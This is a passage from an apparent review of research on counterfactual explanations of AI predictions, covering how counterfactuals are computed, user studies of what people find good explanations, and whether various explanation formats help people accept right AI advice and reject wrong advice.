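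If counterfactuals prompt people to think about causes, they may do so even where it isn't justified. Most models learn which features go together with an outcome, not which features produce it. A model might predict a high salary for people who wear expensive clothes, but buying expensive clothes won't raise anyone's pay. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether a counterfactual would lead people to mistake this kind of correlation for a cause.

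Their 93 online participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted to earn more. They considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, expensive haircuts and an office plant. One group (30 people) heard nothing about AI. A second (31) learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third (32) also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant. Participants rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how well each factor went with a high salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it.

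People who read the counterfactuals recommended action more strongly than either other group (p < 0.001 for both), while the prediction alone had no significant effect on recommendations. Compared with the prediction alone, counterfactuals did not significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted salary (p = 0.36). They seem to have changed beliefs about what would happen if Tom acted, which is the mistake the researchers were looking for. The effect was small, and it did not appear for the degree or for working in the public or private sector, which people already regarded as causes of higher pay.

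The sentence about the office plant was true of the invented model, and would mislead Tom only because he wanted a higher salary, not a higher prediction. The loan applicant, by contrast, wants the bank to approve her loan, and paying off debt would change the model's advice whether or not it made her more likely to repay. The loan officer is closer to Tom's adviser. If the officer concludes from the counterfactual that lower debt payments would make this applicant a safe borrower, she has drawn a conclusion about the world from a fact about the model. The practical argument for counterfactuals is therefore stronger for people who want a different decision than for people who want a different outcome.

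Tešić and Hahn then tried to correct the mistake with 271 new participants. Half read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor's correlation with a high salary does not mean it causes one. For people who saw counterfactuals, the note added that these explanations also described correlations, not causes. Without the note, counterfactuals again led to stronger recommendations. People who read both the note and the counterfactuals made significantly weaker recommendations than those who read counterfactuals without the note (p = 0.01), and no stronger ones than people who saw only the prediction.

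The experiments had no group that read causal explanations, such as "because he has no office plant", so they don't show that counterfactuals mislead people more than these do. Participants also read the correction on its own page and saw a reminder before they answered the questions, so the same warning printed once in a bank's training manual might have less effect.

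## What makes a counterfactual explanation good in people's judgement?

Software that produces counterfactuals has to choose among many possible ones, and it chooses according to its designers' ideas of a good explanation. Designers usually want a counterfactual to change few features (sparsity), describe a case that could really exist (plausibility) and involve changes the person could make (actionability). Researchers have seldom tested these criteria with people, and the results so far support them only in part.

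### Searching for the smallest change

Many methods build on a formula that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell set out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). For a case x, the software looks for the changed case x′ with the lowest value of

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and keeps raising λ until the model's answer for x′ is close enough to the desired one. Here f(x′) is the model's score for the changed case and y′ is the target score, so the first term is a penalty for missing the target. The second term, d, is the distance between the two cases, a penalty for changing too much. The number λ sets how heavily a miss counts against a change. Training a model involves a similar calculation, except that training adjusts the model's weights to fit the data. In this search the weights stay fixed and the software adjusts the data.

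Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance feature by feature:

d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x′₁| ÷ MAD₁ + |x₂ − x′₂| ÷ MAD₂ + …

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of a feature's values from their median. If five borrowers earn €25,000, €30,000, €40,000, €48,000 and €90,000, the median is €40,000. Their distances from it are €15,000, €10,000, €0, €8,000 and €50,000, so the MAD is €10,000. It would be the same if the richest borrower earned €1 million, so one unusual record cannot distort the scale.

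Suppose the bank's MADs are €10,000 for income, 10 percentage points for debt payments, three years in the job, one missed payment and €5,000 for the loan. The applicant scores 36 and needs 50. If the software changes only her debt payments and λ is 0.01, the total is lowest when they are 33% of income. Her score is then 45, so the miss adds 0.01 × 5² = 0.25 and the change adds 0.9, for a total of 1.15. Reducing them to 28% would give a total of 1.4, so the software returns the 33% file, which the model would still refuse. With λ at 0.1 the best value is 28.5% and the score is 49.5, and with λ at 1 they are 28.05% and 49.95. A designer would then round the result to 28% or give a range.

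An income of €50,000 would also bring her to 50 at a distance of 1.4. So would any mixture of the two changes, such as an income of €43,000 with debt payments of 35%. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine which one to present. With a more complex model, the search can also stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues run it several times from random starting values and keep the best result. They suggest that the others can serve as alternative explanations.

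The choice of distance measure has a large effect on which counterfactual is nearest. If the software squared the scaled differences before adding them, many small changes would count as a shorter distance than one large change. The nearest counterfactual would then change all five features. It would raise the applicant's income by about €4,300, cut her debt payments by 4.3 points, add nine months to her time in the job, reduce the loan by €1,100 and lower her missed payments from 2 to 1.7, which is impossible because missed payments are counted in whole numbers.

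Wachter and colleagues had the same problems with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. With squared differences and no scaling, one counterfactual gave a student an earlier grade average of −1.6. With the MAD formula, the explanations changed only the entrance exam score and, for black students, their race.

### When the three aims conflict

The table shows four counterfactuals for the loan applicant. The model would approve every one of them.

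| Counterfactual | Features changed | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments of 28% | 1 | 1.4 | 50 |
| A loan of minus €4,000 | 1 | 2.8 | 50 |
| Debt payments of 34% and a loan of €4,000 | 2 | 2.0 | 50 |
| The file of a real borrower whom the bank approved: income €42,000, debt payments 33%, six years in the job, one missed payment, loan €11,000 | 5 | 3.4 | 62 |

The first counterfactual is sparse and the closest of the four. It may not be very plausible, since people with so little debt perhaps rarely miss two payments. The applicant may also be unable to pay off a third of what she owes. The second is just as sparse, but absurd. The third changes two features, but she could manage it if she can clear a small debt and accept a smaller loan. The fourth is plausible because the borrower exists, but it changes every feature, and she can't add two years to her time in the job by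 next week.

Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, describe a compromise that starts from a real case of the other class. Their software copies the real borrower's values into the applicant's file one at a time until the answer changes. The version for sparsity always chooses the value that moves the score most. Here it would first copy the debt payments of 33%, which takes her score to 45, and then the single missed payment, which takes it to 53. The resulting counterfactual changes two values, both to ones that a real borrower had. In a comparison across 40 data sets, Brughmans and colleagues still found a trade-off between making counterfactuals plausible and keeping them sparse or close.

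Designers therefore have to decide which aim matters most, and they have mostly done so without asking users. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 100 methods for producing counterfactuals. The 21% figure in the previous section comes from their review and counts only tests of a specific method. If tests of the general idea of counterfactuals are included, 36 of the papers had a user study, but researchers compared one method with another in only seven. Keane and colleagues add that many of the studies had too few participants or poor statistics, and they warn that the field may be fine-tuning differences that no user can notice.

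Stefanowski (2026) makes much the same complaint about explainable AI as a whole in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, so the situation doesn't seem to have changed a lot.

### How few changes do people want?

Designers justify sparsity by the limits of memory. Brughmans and colleagues cite psychological research in which people could process only five to nine pieces of information at once. This is a reason to avoid changing twenty features, but it gives little reason to prefer one change to three. Keane and colleagues found that designers' recommendations ranged from one or two changed features to between 8 and 30.

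In 2020, Maximilian Förster and colleagues at the University of Ulm ran the first direct tests, a series of studies that varied how many features changed in the explanations. According to Keane and colleagues, people rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with one. Perhaps a single change seems too slight a reason for an important decision. These ratings don't show that people understood the model better with two or three changes. Earlier experiments that found benefits from counterfactuals can't settle that question either, because they only used explanations with one change.

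The number of features a counterfactual changes is also a crude measure of how much a person would have to change. Brughmans and colleagues point out that a $200 raise and a $10,000 raise are equally sparse, since each changes only income.

### Do learners need plausible counterfactuals?

Plausibility became a concern because the closest counterfactual can be a case that could never occur. Keane and colleagues mention a house with 2.312 rooms, and a brain recording whose closest counterfactual contained an unnatural spike. They cite a study in which up to 36% of the counterfactuals from some methods lay outside the range of realistic data. Software for generating plausible counterfactuals therefore keeps them close to the training data or takes them directly from it.

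Psychologists use the word "plausible" differently. Some call an imagined event plausible if it is easy to picture or likely to happen. Others call it plausible if it differs little from what actually happened. By the last definition, the closest counterfactual is the most plausible, even if the training data contain nothing like it.

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) introduced a game for testing counterfactual explanations on people who can't have prior knowledge of the task. The player is a zookeeper who feeds a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. A model that the player can't see determines whether the mixture makes the pack grow or shrink. The game has 12 feeding rounds. After every second round, the player sees their last two choices and, in the counterfactual condition, an alternative to each that would have worked better.

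In two experiments with 45 recruits each, players who saw counterfactuals did better than players who saw only their own past choices, and they rated the feedback as more usable. Measured gains in performance are rarer than gains in ratings, but this one was to be expected, since only the counterfactual group learned about mixtures it had not tried.

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) used the game to compare two kinds of counterfactual. One group saw the closest better mixture, and the other saw the closest better mixture that occurred in the model's training data, which the researchers defined as plausible. They expected the plausible kind to teach people more by giving them a more accurate picture of the data. They recruited 100 people online and removed 26 for inattentive or careless play, leaving 40 in the closest group and 34 in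 the plausible group.

The closest group did better. Its packs grew faster over the game (p = 0.017 for the difference in growth) and were significantly larger in the last two rounds, with a Cohen's d of 0.69 in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. The groups took about the same time to decide. They also rated the explanations almost the same, for example 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5 for how much the feedback had helped them, so a survey alone would not have revealed the difference in performance.

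The group that did better at feeding did not show better knowledge of the rules. At the end, players said which of the five plants mattered. On average, the closest group classified 2.85 plants correctly and the plausible group 3.21, where guessing would give 2.5. The difference between the groups was not significant, but only the plausible group did reliably better than guessing. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the closest mixtures were easier to take in because they differed less from what the player had just done. They may also have allowed a clearer comparison. If only one plant changes, a player can see what made the difference, whereas a mixture from the training data may change plants that have no effect.

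The scoring makes the size of the advantage uncertain. Each round multiplied the pack by the model's growth rate, which could be anything from 0 to 2, so six perfect rounds would turn 10 aliens into 640. A few very successful players could account for much of the gap in the last rounds. Kuhl and colleagues later replaced multiplication with addition in the Alien Zoo for this reason, but only for the comparison with no explanation.

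The result may also depend on the players' ignorance of what aliens eat, since no mixture could look odd to them. A loan officer knows what borrowers are like and would notice an impossible file. An implausible counterfactual might distract her, or it might usefully show her that the model behaves strangely. The Ulm group also developed a method for "coherent" counterfactuals, which are meant to fit the user's own reality. This is closer to what an experienced person would mean by plausible.

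### Changes that a person can make

Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, separate two requirements that designers often confuse. A feasible counterfactual respects the way features depend on each other, so it would not advise someone to get a master's degree without getting older. An actionable counterfactual must also be something the particular person could reasonably do. Earning another $10,000 a year, for example, may be easy for someone well off but impossible for someone poor. Software can check feasibility against rules that experts write down once, but it needs information about the person to check actionability.

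Actionable advice can also stop working when banks retrain their models on new data. An applicant who spends a year paying off debts as advised may still be refused by the new model. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a set period. Ferrario and Loi propose that lenders keep the counterfactuals they have given out and take them into account when they retrain. Plausible counterfactuals may stay valid longer than merely close ones, since models trained on the same data tend to disagree most about cases unlike their training data.

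There is little evidence on whether people value actionability or learn more from it. Keane and colleagues found no good evidence on how people respond to features they can change compared with features they can't. The small smart-building study in the previous section is only weak evidence that people value actionability. VanNostrand and colleagues (2024) studied how the type and presentation of a counterfactual affect lay people's understanding of automated decisions. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, cite that study and two others as evidence that counterfactuals can improve comprehension without raising trust or satisfaction, or raise trust or satisfaction without improving comprehension. So a designer testing whether actionable advice works has to measure understanding and satisfaction separately.

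Showing only actionable counterfactuals can also hide what a prediction depends on. No law student could act on "If your exam score had been 33.5 and you had been white", but it shows that the model's prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race was irrelevant. Keane and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that left out sensitive features such as race and gender misled people into trusting a model more. Actionable counterfactuals may serve a loan applicant best, but a loan officer also has to judge the model, so she needs to see the non-actionable ones too.

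### Changing a picture

For an image, a counterfactual is an edited picture that the classifier labels differently. Searching with the formula alone often produces changes too faint for anyone to see, as in the 2021 experiment with ResNet-34. Wachter and colleagues therefore warned against relying on counterfactuals for images until researchers could better describe what makes an image realistic. Newer software uses image generators to keep the edited picture realistic.

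Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that designers focus too narrowly on realistic pictures and the smallest possible change. Suppose a face falls near a classifier's boundary between smiling and serious. The smallest change that flips the label may be a faint scatter of unrelated pixels, while a clear change to the mouth alone is larger but more informative. In another of their examples, a classifier stops labelling a person blond if the software darkens the hair, and also if it adds a beard. The beard picture exposes a fault in the classifier, so even a crude version is more useful than a beautiful picture that reveals no fault.

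Bender and colleagues' software smooths out small quirks in the classifier's responses, restricts each edit to a few parts of the picture, and blocks parts it has already changed so that the next counterfactual must differ. They evaluate it with computed measures of the qualities they recommend.

### Can computed scores stand in for people's ratings?

Most papers on counterfactual methods use such measures. Since the measures often conflict, Stefanowski reports that no method comes out best overall. He and his colleagues generate counterfactuals with several methods and discard any for which another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the loan table, they would discard the counterfactual with a loan of minus €4,000, because the one with debt payments of 28% changes no more features, is closer to the original case and is more plausible. They then use a second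 calculation to pick one of the rest. This is a sensible way to handle conflicting measures if the measures reflect something people care about.

Liedeker and colleagues tested that assumption. They generated counterfactuals for three public data sets, on whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven weight categories a person falls into, and whether a patient has heart disease. They then chose 85 of the counterfactuals to cover a wide range of scores on seven common measures.

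| Measure | What the software calculates | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed | Low |
| Proximity | Total size of the changes | Low |
| Closeness | Average distance from the changed case to its five nearest training cases | Low |
| Diversity | How independent of each other the changed features are | High |
| Oracle score | Probability of the new class according to the model, multiplied by the probability according to a second model | High |
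| Trust score | Distance to training cases of the nearest other class, divided by distance to those of the new class | High |
| Completeness | Share of the importance of the model's top five features that the changed features carry | High |

Some of these qualities conflict by design. Cutting the loan applicant's debt payments changes only one feature, which accounts for 12 of the 28 points in her feature attribution, so its completeness is 43%. The approved borrower's file differs from hers in all five features, so its completeness is 100%.

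The 167 online participants each saw 12 counterfactuals in a table with the changes highlighted. For each one, they answered five questions on a four-point scale: whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of answers. Because the five answers tended to rise and fall together, Liedeker and colleagues also averaged them into one quality score.

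Over all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with that average (r = 0.31, p = 0.004). The other six metrics had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1. The correlations also differed by topic. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64), which Liedeker and colleagues take to mean that people wanted fewer and smaller changes. For weight categories, diversity, trust score and completeness had positive correlations (0.37 to 0.52), which they interpret as a preference for fuller explanations. For heart disease, they found no significant correlations.

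The direction of these preferences is uncertain. The rating scale ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and Liedeker and colleagues don't say whether they reversed it before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, people preferred mushroom explanations with more changes, and higher trust scores went with worse ratings. Either way, the overall correlations are weak and the data sets give conflicting results.

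Combining the measures did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations in five kinds of statistical model and tested how well each predicted ratings not used to fit it. On average, every kind of model did worse than guessing the mean rating. In the example they report in detail, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination used three measures and explained about a third of the variation. Adding more measures made the predictions worse.

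With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per data set, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more, so it may have missed a moderate link between a measure and people's ratings. All the counterfactuals also came from a single method that already favours close and plausible cases. Very bad explanations, which would have scored poorly on both the measures and people's ratings, were perhaps too rare to affect the correlations.

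Reporting fewer changed features or a shorter distance than rival methods does not show that people will find a method's explanations better. Even a measure that predicted people's ratings perfectly would not be enough to choose the explanations that help people learn. In the Alien Zoo, players rated the closest and the plausible counterfactuals about equally, but those shown one kind learned to feed the aliens better than those shown the other.

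## Do counterfactual explanations help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice?

Players in the Alien Zoo learned from counterfactuals, but they had no advice to accept or reject. A counterfactual can help the loan officer judge the AI's advice only if counterfactuals tend to look different when the advice is wrong.

### How a counterfactual can expose a wrong answer, and how it can fail to

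A counterfactual explanation sometimes names a change that should not matter. Suppose a bank's model used the date of the application, and the loan officer read that the model would have advised approval if the applicant had applied on a Tuesday. The day has no bearing on whether she will repay, so the officer has a reason to distrust the advice to refuse. People can look for bias the same way, by checking whether changing only a person's race or gender would change the advice.

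A counterfactual can also expose a mistake in the file. The invented applicant scored 36 with two missed payments and would have scored 52 with none. If the officer knows that a fault at the bank caused both missed payments, she can tell from the counterfactual that the advice on a corrected file would be to approve. The feature attribution could mislead her because it deducted 8 points for the missed payments relative to an average borrower, who has missed one. Adding 8 points to 36 gives 44, which is still a refusal.

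However, many wrong answers come with sensible counterfactuals. The formula that finds them uses the model's score and the distance between two cases, but not whether the borrower repays. Two applicants with identical files get the same counterfactual, even if one will repay and the other will default. If an applicant has just signed a contract for a better job that isn't in the file, the refusal may be a mistake. The officer will still read that lower debt payments would have led to approval, which sounds sensible. This may even reassure her, since Tešić and Hahn's participants readily took facts about a model for facts about the world.

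An odd counterfactual doesn't prove the answer wrong either. An applicant may still be a bad risk even if the model would have approved him on a Tuesday. So an officer who rejects advice because its counterfactual is odd can catch some errors, but she may also reject good advice.

### Therapists and lay people judging stroke patients

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, expected counterfactuals to make people examine an AI's answer more critically. Seven experienced therapists and ten students with no experience in stroke rehabilitation watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. They scored how far the arm moved and whether the patient compensated with other joints, for example by leaning. Each participant first scored the video alone, then gave a final score after seeing the AI's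 score with an explanation.

Everyone used two versions of the software, in random order. One version showed the three features that counted most towards the AI's score, in a chart comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The other added counterfactuals in words, such as how much smaller two joint movements would have to be for the score to drop from full to limited range. The experiment therefore tested what counterfactuals add to highlighted features. Nobody saw the AI's score without an explanation. In each version, the AI was right on three cases and wrong on five.

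People agreed with the AI less often when they saw counterfactuals, whether the AI was right or wrong. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Group | AI output | Decisions per version | Fewer agreements with counterfactuals | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | Wrong | 35 | 11 | 31 |
| Therapists | Right | 21 | 6 | 29 |
| Lay people | Wrong | 50 | 28 | 56 |
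| Lay people | Right | 30 | 4 | 13 |

Lee and Chew summarise this as a 21% reduction in overreliance, but that figure is the net gain in right decisions (29 out of 136). The therapists rejected right and wrong outputs more often by almost the same margin, so they seem to have become more sceptical without becoming more selective. They gained only because the AI was wrong in most cases. If it had been right 80% of the time, the same drops would have made the therapists about 17 points less accurate and left the lay people about where they were. The model's F1 scores on the full set of videos, 93 out of 100 for range of movement and 79 for compensation, suggest that its errors would be much rarer in practice. (F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses.)

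The lay people's results look better, since they rejected many more wrong outputs and only a few more right ones, but another result suggests that the counterfactuals caused only a small part of this. On the cases where the AI was wrong, the lay people's F1 score fell by 18.0 points from their first answers when they saw highlighted features, and by 14.0 points when they also saw counterfactuals. The therapists' scores fell by 8.6 and 2.8 points. The falls were therefore four to six points smaller with counterfactuals, a far smaller difference than the drops of 56 and 31 points in the table. Much of the gap in the table was probably there before anyone saw an explanation, perhaps because one set of videos was easier to judge.

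Participants may also have rejected more outputs because the counterfactuals confused them. They had to work out what it meant for a shoulder measure to fall to 0.65, and one therapist said that the text "could be more confusing". Decisions took 75 seconds on average with counterfactuals and 57 without. Participants rated the version with only highlighted features as more useful and less frustrating, although they split evenly on which version they preferred. They rated their trust at 74 out of 100 for the version with only highlighted features and 45 for the version with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew regard the lower figure as better calibrated because the AI was right in 37.5% of the cases, but participants were rating their trust, not estimating how often the AI was right.

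The lay people relied on wrong outputs more than the therapists did in both versions. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a similar pattern in dermatology, where explanations written by a language model made lay people more inclined to defer to the AI, while experienced doctors better resisted its wrong advice. Wang and Yin, cited by Lee and Chew, compared four explanation formats and also found that the effects can depend on how much people know about the subject.

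### A range instead of a single value

A counterfactual can also give a range of values. The loan officer might read that the model would have approved the applicant if anywhere between 18% and 28% of her income had gone to debt payments. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested such ranges on 236 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who estimated house prices in an artificial data set modelled on the Dutch market. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the AI's predictions with no explanation, with feature scores, with single-value counterfactuals or with ranges. Both kinds of counterfactual described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at €50,000 less.

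In the first 20 trials, participants saw a house's features, the AI's predicted price and, if their group had one, an explanation, then estimated the true price. The group shown ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group with no explanation (p < 0.05). The groups shown single values (p = 0.079) and feature scores (p = 0.163) did not. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, although Röber and colleagues conclude that the results clearly show the superiority of ranges. On the standardised scale of the analysis, ranges reduced errors by 0.164 and single values by 0.123, so the two effects were close.

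Röber and colleagues treat these smaller errors as a sign that people understood the model better. But people could also make smaller errors by moving closer to the AI's prediction, which was on the screen. The next 20 trials tested understanding better, because participants saw only the house and had to guess both its true price and the AI's prediction. The four groups did about equally well on these trials.

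In the last 30 trials, participants saw only the house and chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. Accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card. The group with ranges chose the AI significantly more often than the group with no explanation (p < 0.01), but the other two groups did not. This difference disappeared in the half of the trials where the researchers hid three of the house's ten features. Röber and colleagues measured trust by these choices rather than relying on ratings.

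This experiment could detect whether people relied on the AI more, but not whether they relied on it more appropriately. Participants chose whether to use the AI before seeing any prediction, so they were judging it in general and had no particular advice to accept or reject. When they chose the AI, they gave no estimate of their own, so we can't tell whether they would have done better alone. People who made their own estimates tended to make larger errors than the AI, so relying on it more was probably a good policy on average. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the extra trust was justified.

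In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the most detailed form of advice led people to follow right advice or reject wrong advice in 66.9% of cases, up from 61.8%. The share rose because people followed a mostly accurate AI more often, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Contrasting the AI's choice with the likely human one

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would change the AI's answer, while a contrastive explanation can compare two answers to the same case. The distinction blurs when there are only two possible answers, but it matters for a doctor choosing among several treatments. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) proposed that the software compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably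 have made.

Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, who is 62, has been fairly inactive, and wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. To predict people's choices, the researchers first collected answers from lay people who had no help. The researchers described how well each exercise matched a person's fitness, goals and preferences, and fitted weights to these features so that the exercises people chose scored higher than those they passed over. They fitted a second set of weights to an exercise scientist's rankings, which defined the right answers. The likely human choice was the exercise, other than the right answer, that scored highest on the lay people's weights.

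The software then compares the two exercises feature by feature, using the expert's weights. For example, with invented numbers, pilates might get 3 points for flexibility, 1 for muscle and 1 for being an indoor activity, while resistance training gets 0, 2 and 1. The differences are +3, −1 and 0, so the explanation mentions flexibility and muscle but not that both are indoor activities. The language model GPT-4 turned such differences into a short text. In Natalie's case, participants read that many people would choose resistance training but that the AI suggested pilates because it does more for flexibility.

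The 628 participants answered five questions alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and five more alone. The AI was simulated and was right on ten of the 14 questions (71.4%). One group saw no AI, and another saw a standard explanation that listed all the reasons for the AI's choice. The remaining groups saw explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the predicted human choice, a random alternative, or the person's own first answer. The last column of the table is adjusted for people's scores on the first five questions.

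| Group | Correct during the 14 questions | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | – | 32% |
| All reasons for the AI's choice | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who saw a contrast with the choice they were predicted to make scored 47% when they later worked alone, significantly higher than the 39% scored by people who saw the standard explanation (p = 0.02). That difference is less than half a question out of five. People who saw random alternatives scored 41%. The difference between 41% and 47% was not quite significant (p = 0.09), but it suggests that a comparison teaches people more when the alternative is one they would probably have chosen. Learning did not correlate with how competent people felt.

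The contrasts did not help people judge the advice. All the groups with AI followed wrong suggestions at similar rates, including the group shown random alternatives (54%). By a rough calculation from the averages, people with AI followed about 73% of its right suggestions, so they distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones only weakly. If they had accepted every suggestion, they would have been correct 71% of the time, well above any group in the table.

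Buçinca and colleagues point out that their design may have hidden a benefit. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the most popular wrong exercise, and the explanation compared this with the second most popular wrong one, so people had to choose between two wrong options. In the group with predicted choices, the option labelled as many people's choice was never correct. The designers of a real system wouldn't know the right answer, so the likely human choice would sometimes be right when the AI was wrong. People would then see the right answer beside an explanation of why the AI's choice was supposedly better. We don't yet know whether they would spot the error or be persuaded to reject the right answer.

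Giving people reasons against the AI's answer may work better than only giving reasons for it. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier experiments found that people overrelied on the AI less when explanations included evidence for other answers. Buçinca and colleagues cite a similar result for fact-checking with a language model, where people saw reasons why a claim might be true and why it might be false. In their own experiment, the explanations always favoured the AI's choice, even when it was wrong.

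More recent work on contrastive explanations has not settled the question. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which concerns software that acts on goals and beliefs, contrastive explanations led to higher trust, self-rated understanding and confidence that the system was correct than full explanations did. Higher confidence helps only if the system is correct. The paper also recommends making sure that the contrast matches what the user expected, which may be hard to automate. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, asked people which alternative someone had in mind when asking why an event had happened. The language model GPT-5.2's most frequent answer matched the most common human answer in ten of 15 short stories.

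### Learning for the next decision

The gain in unaided skill that Buçinca and colleagues found is unusual, because AI help often improves people's decisions without teaching them much. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites an experiment in which school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who practised without one. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this problem. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, and their skill depended more on how much they still reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help.

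People who know more about exercise should be better at noticing bad suggestions, so contrasts might reduce overreliance later even though they did not at first. Buçinca and colleagues asked their last five questions right after the practice and without AI advice, so they did not test how long the learning lasts or whether it helps people reject wrong advice.

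## When the formats are tested side by side, which leads to better reliance?

A bank choosing between feature attributions, examples of similar borrowers and counterfactuals can't learn much by comparing an experiment on birds with one on stroke patients, because the tasks, the models and the rates of wrong advice all differ. It needs experiments in which similar people judge the same cases with advice from the same model, and only the explanation varies. Several teams have run such experiments since 2020, and their results conflict.

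### Similar images against attributions

Casolin and colleagues (2024) designed their study to measure reliance. The 274 participants, about half of them psychology students, named the species in 12 bird photographs, with a reference picture of each species available. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12 photographs, but the researchers told participants only that it was about as accurate as an average person.

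One group saw the suggestion with no explanation. A second also saw a SHAP attribution. A third saw the picture's two nearest neighbours in the network's embedding, and a fourth saw those two neighbours with attributions marked on them. The neighbours had no species names, because names would have given information that the attributions lacked.

| Shown with the suggestion | First answers correct | Final answers correct | RAIR | RSR |
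|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Attributions | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Examples with attributions | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

RAIR is eight points higher with examples than with plain advice, but RSR is almost ten points lower. People who saw examples more often switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, but also more often switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. With examples and attributions together, RAIR is nine points higher than with plain advice and RSR is 16 points lower. The loan officer in the first section responded the same way to Explanation A, following the AI more often but no more selectively. Both measures are lower with attributions alone than with plain advice.

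If d′ is calculated from RAIR and RSR as in the loan example, it is about 1.0 for plain advice, 0.8 for examples, 0.6 for examples with attributions and 0.5 for attributions alone. These values are rough because they come from group averages and because Casolin and colleagues entered 50% for anyone who had no case of the relevant kind. Still, they don't suggest that any format helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

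The two groups with examples had a higher RAIR than the attribution group, by 0.3 to 33 points (99% confidence interval), and a lower RSR than the plain-advice group, by 1 to 25 points (95% interval). Their RAIR was not significantly higher than that of the plain-advice group alone, only than that of the plain-advice and attribution groups combined. No format reliably beat plain advice. Every group's final decisions were more accurate than its initial ones and the AI's, and the group without explanations had the highest final accuracy.

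The formats led to different reliance only among people whose first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's. This should worry a bank, because experienced loan officers are more like those people than like the beginners.

In a second task, participants saw four new pictures with an explanation but no suggestion, and guessed what the AI had suggested. When the AI was wrong, people with good examples guessed its answer about 34 percentage points more often than people with good attributions. That comparison is based on a single picture, but it helps explain the results of the first task. Two pictures of the wrong species make it easy to work out which species the AI has named but, as with the mislabelled dog breeds, they don't show that the name is wrong.

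Other comparisons of examples with attributions have had mixed results. In the 2021 experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, people did better with neighbours than with Grad-CAM heatmaps on everyday pictures, but on dog breeds they did better with only a confidence score than with neighbours. Chen and colleagues found that people predicting incomes were more accurate with examples than with attributions. Casolin and colleagues cite an image-classification experiment by Humer and colleagues in which attributions had no significant effect and examples helped people only to identify wrong advice. On the bird task, by contrast, examples did harm when the advice was wrong.

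They also cite a 2022 clinical experiment by Du and colleagues, in which people accepted the system's recommendations about equally often with either format. Acceptance rates alone don't show whether people accepted the right recommendations.

### Examples against rules

A rule-based explanation states a condition under which the model gives its answer, for instance that it refuses any applicant whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a loose version of this format with examples. Participants judged from photographs of 24 plates of food whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave recommendations, 75% of which were right.

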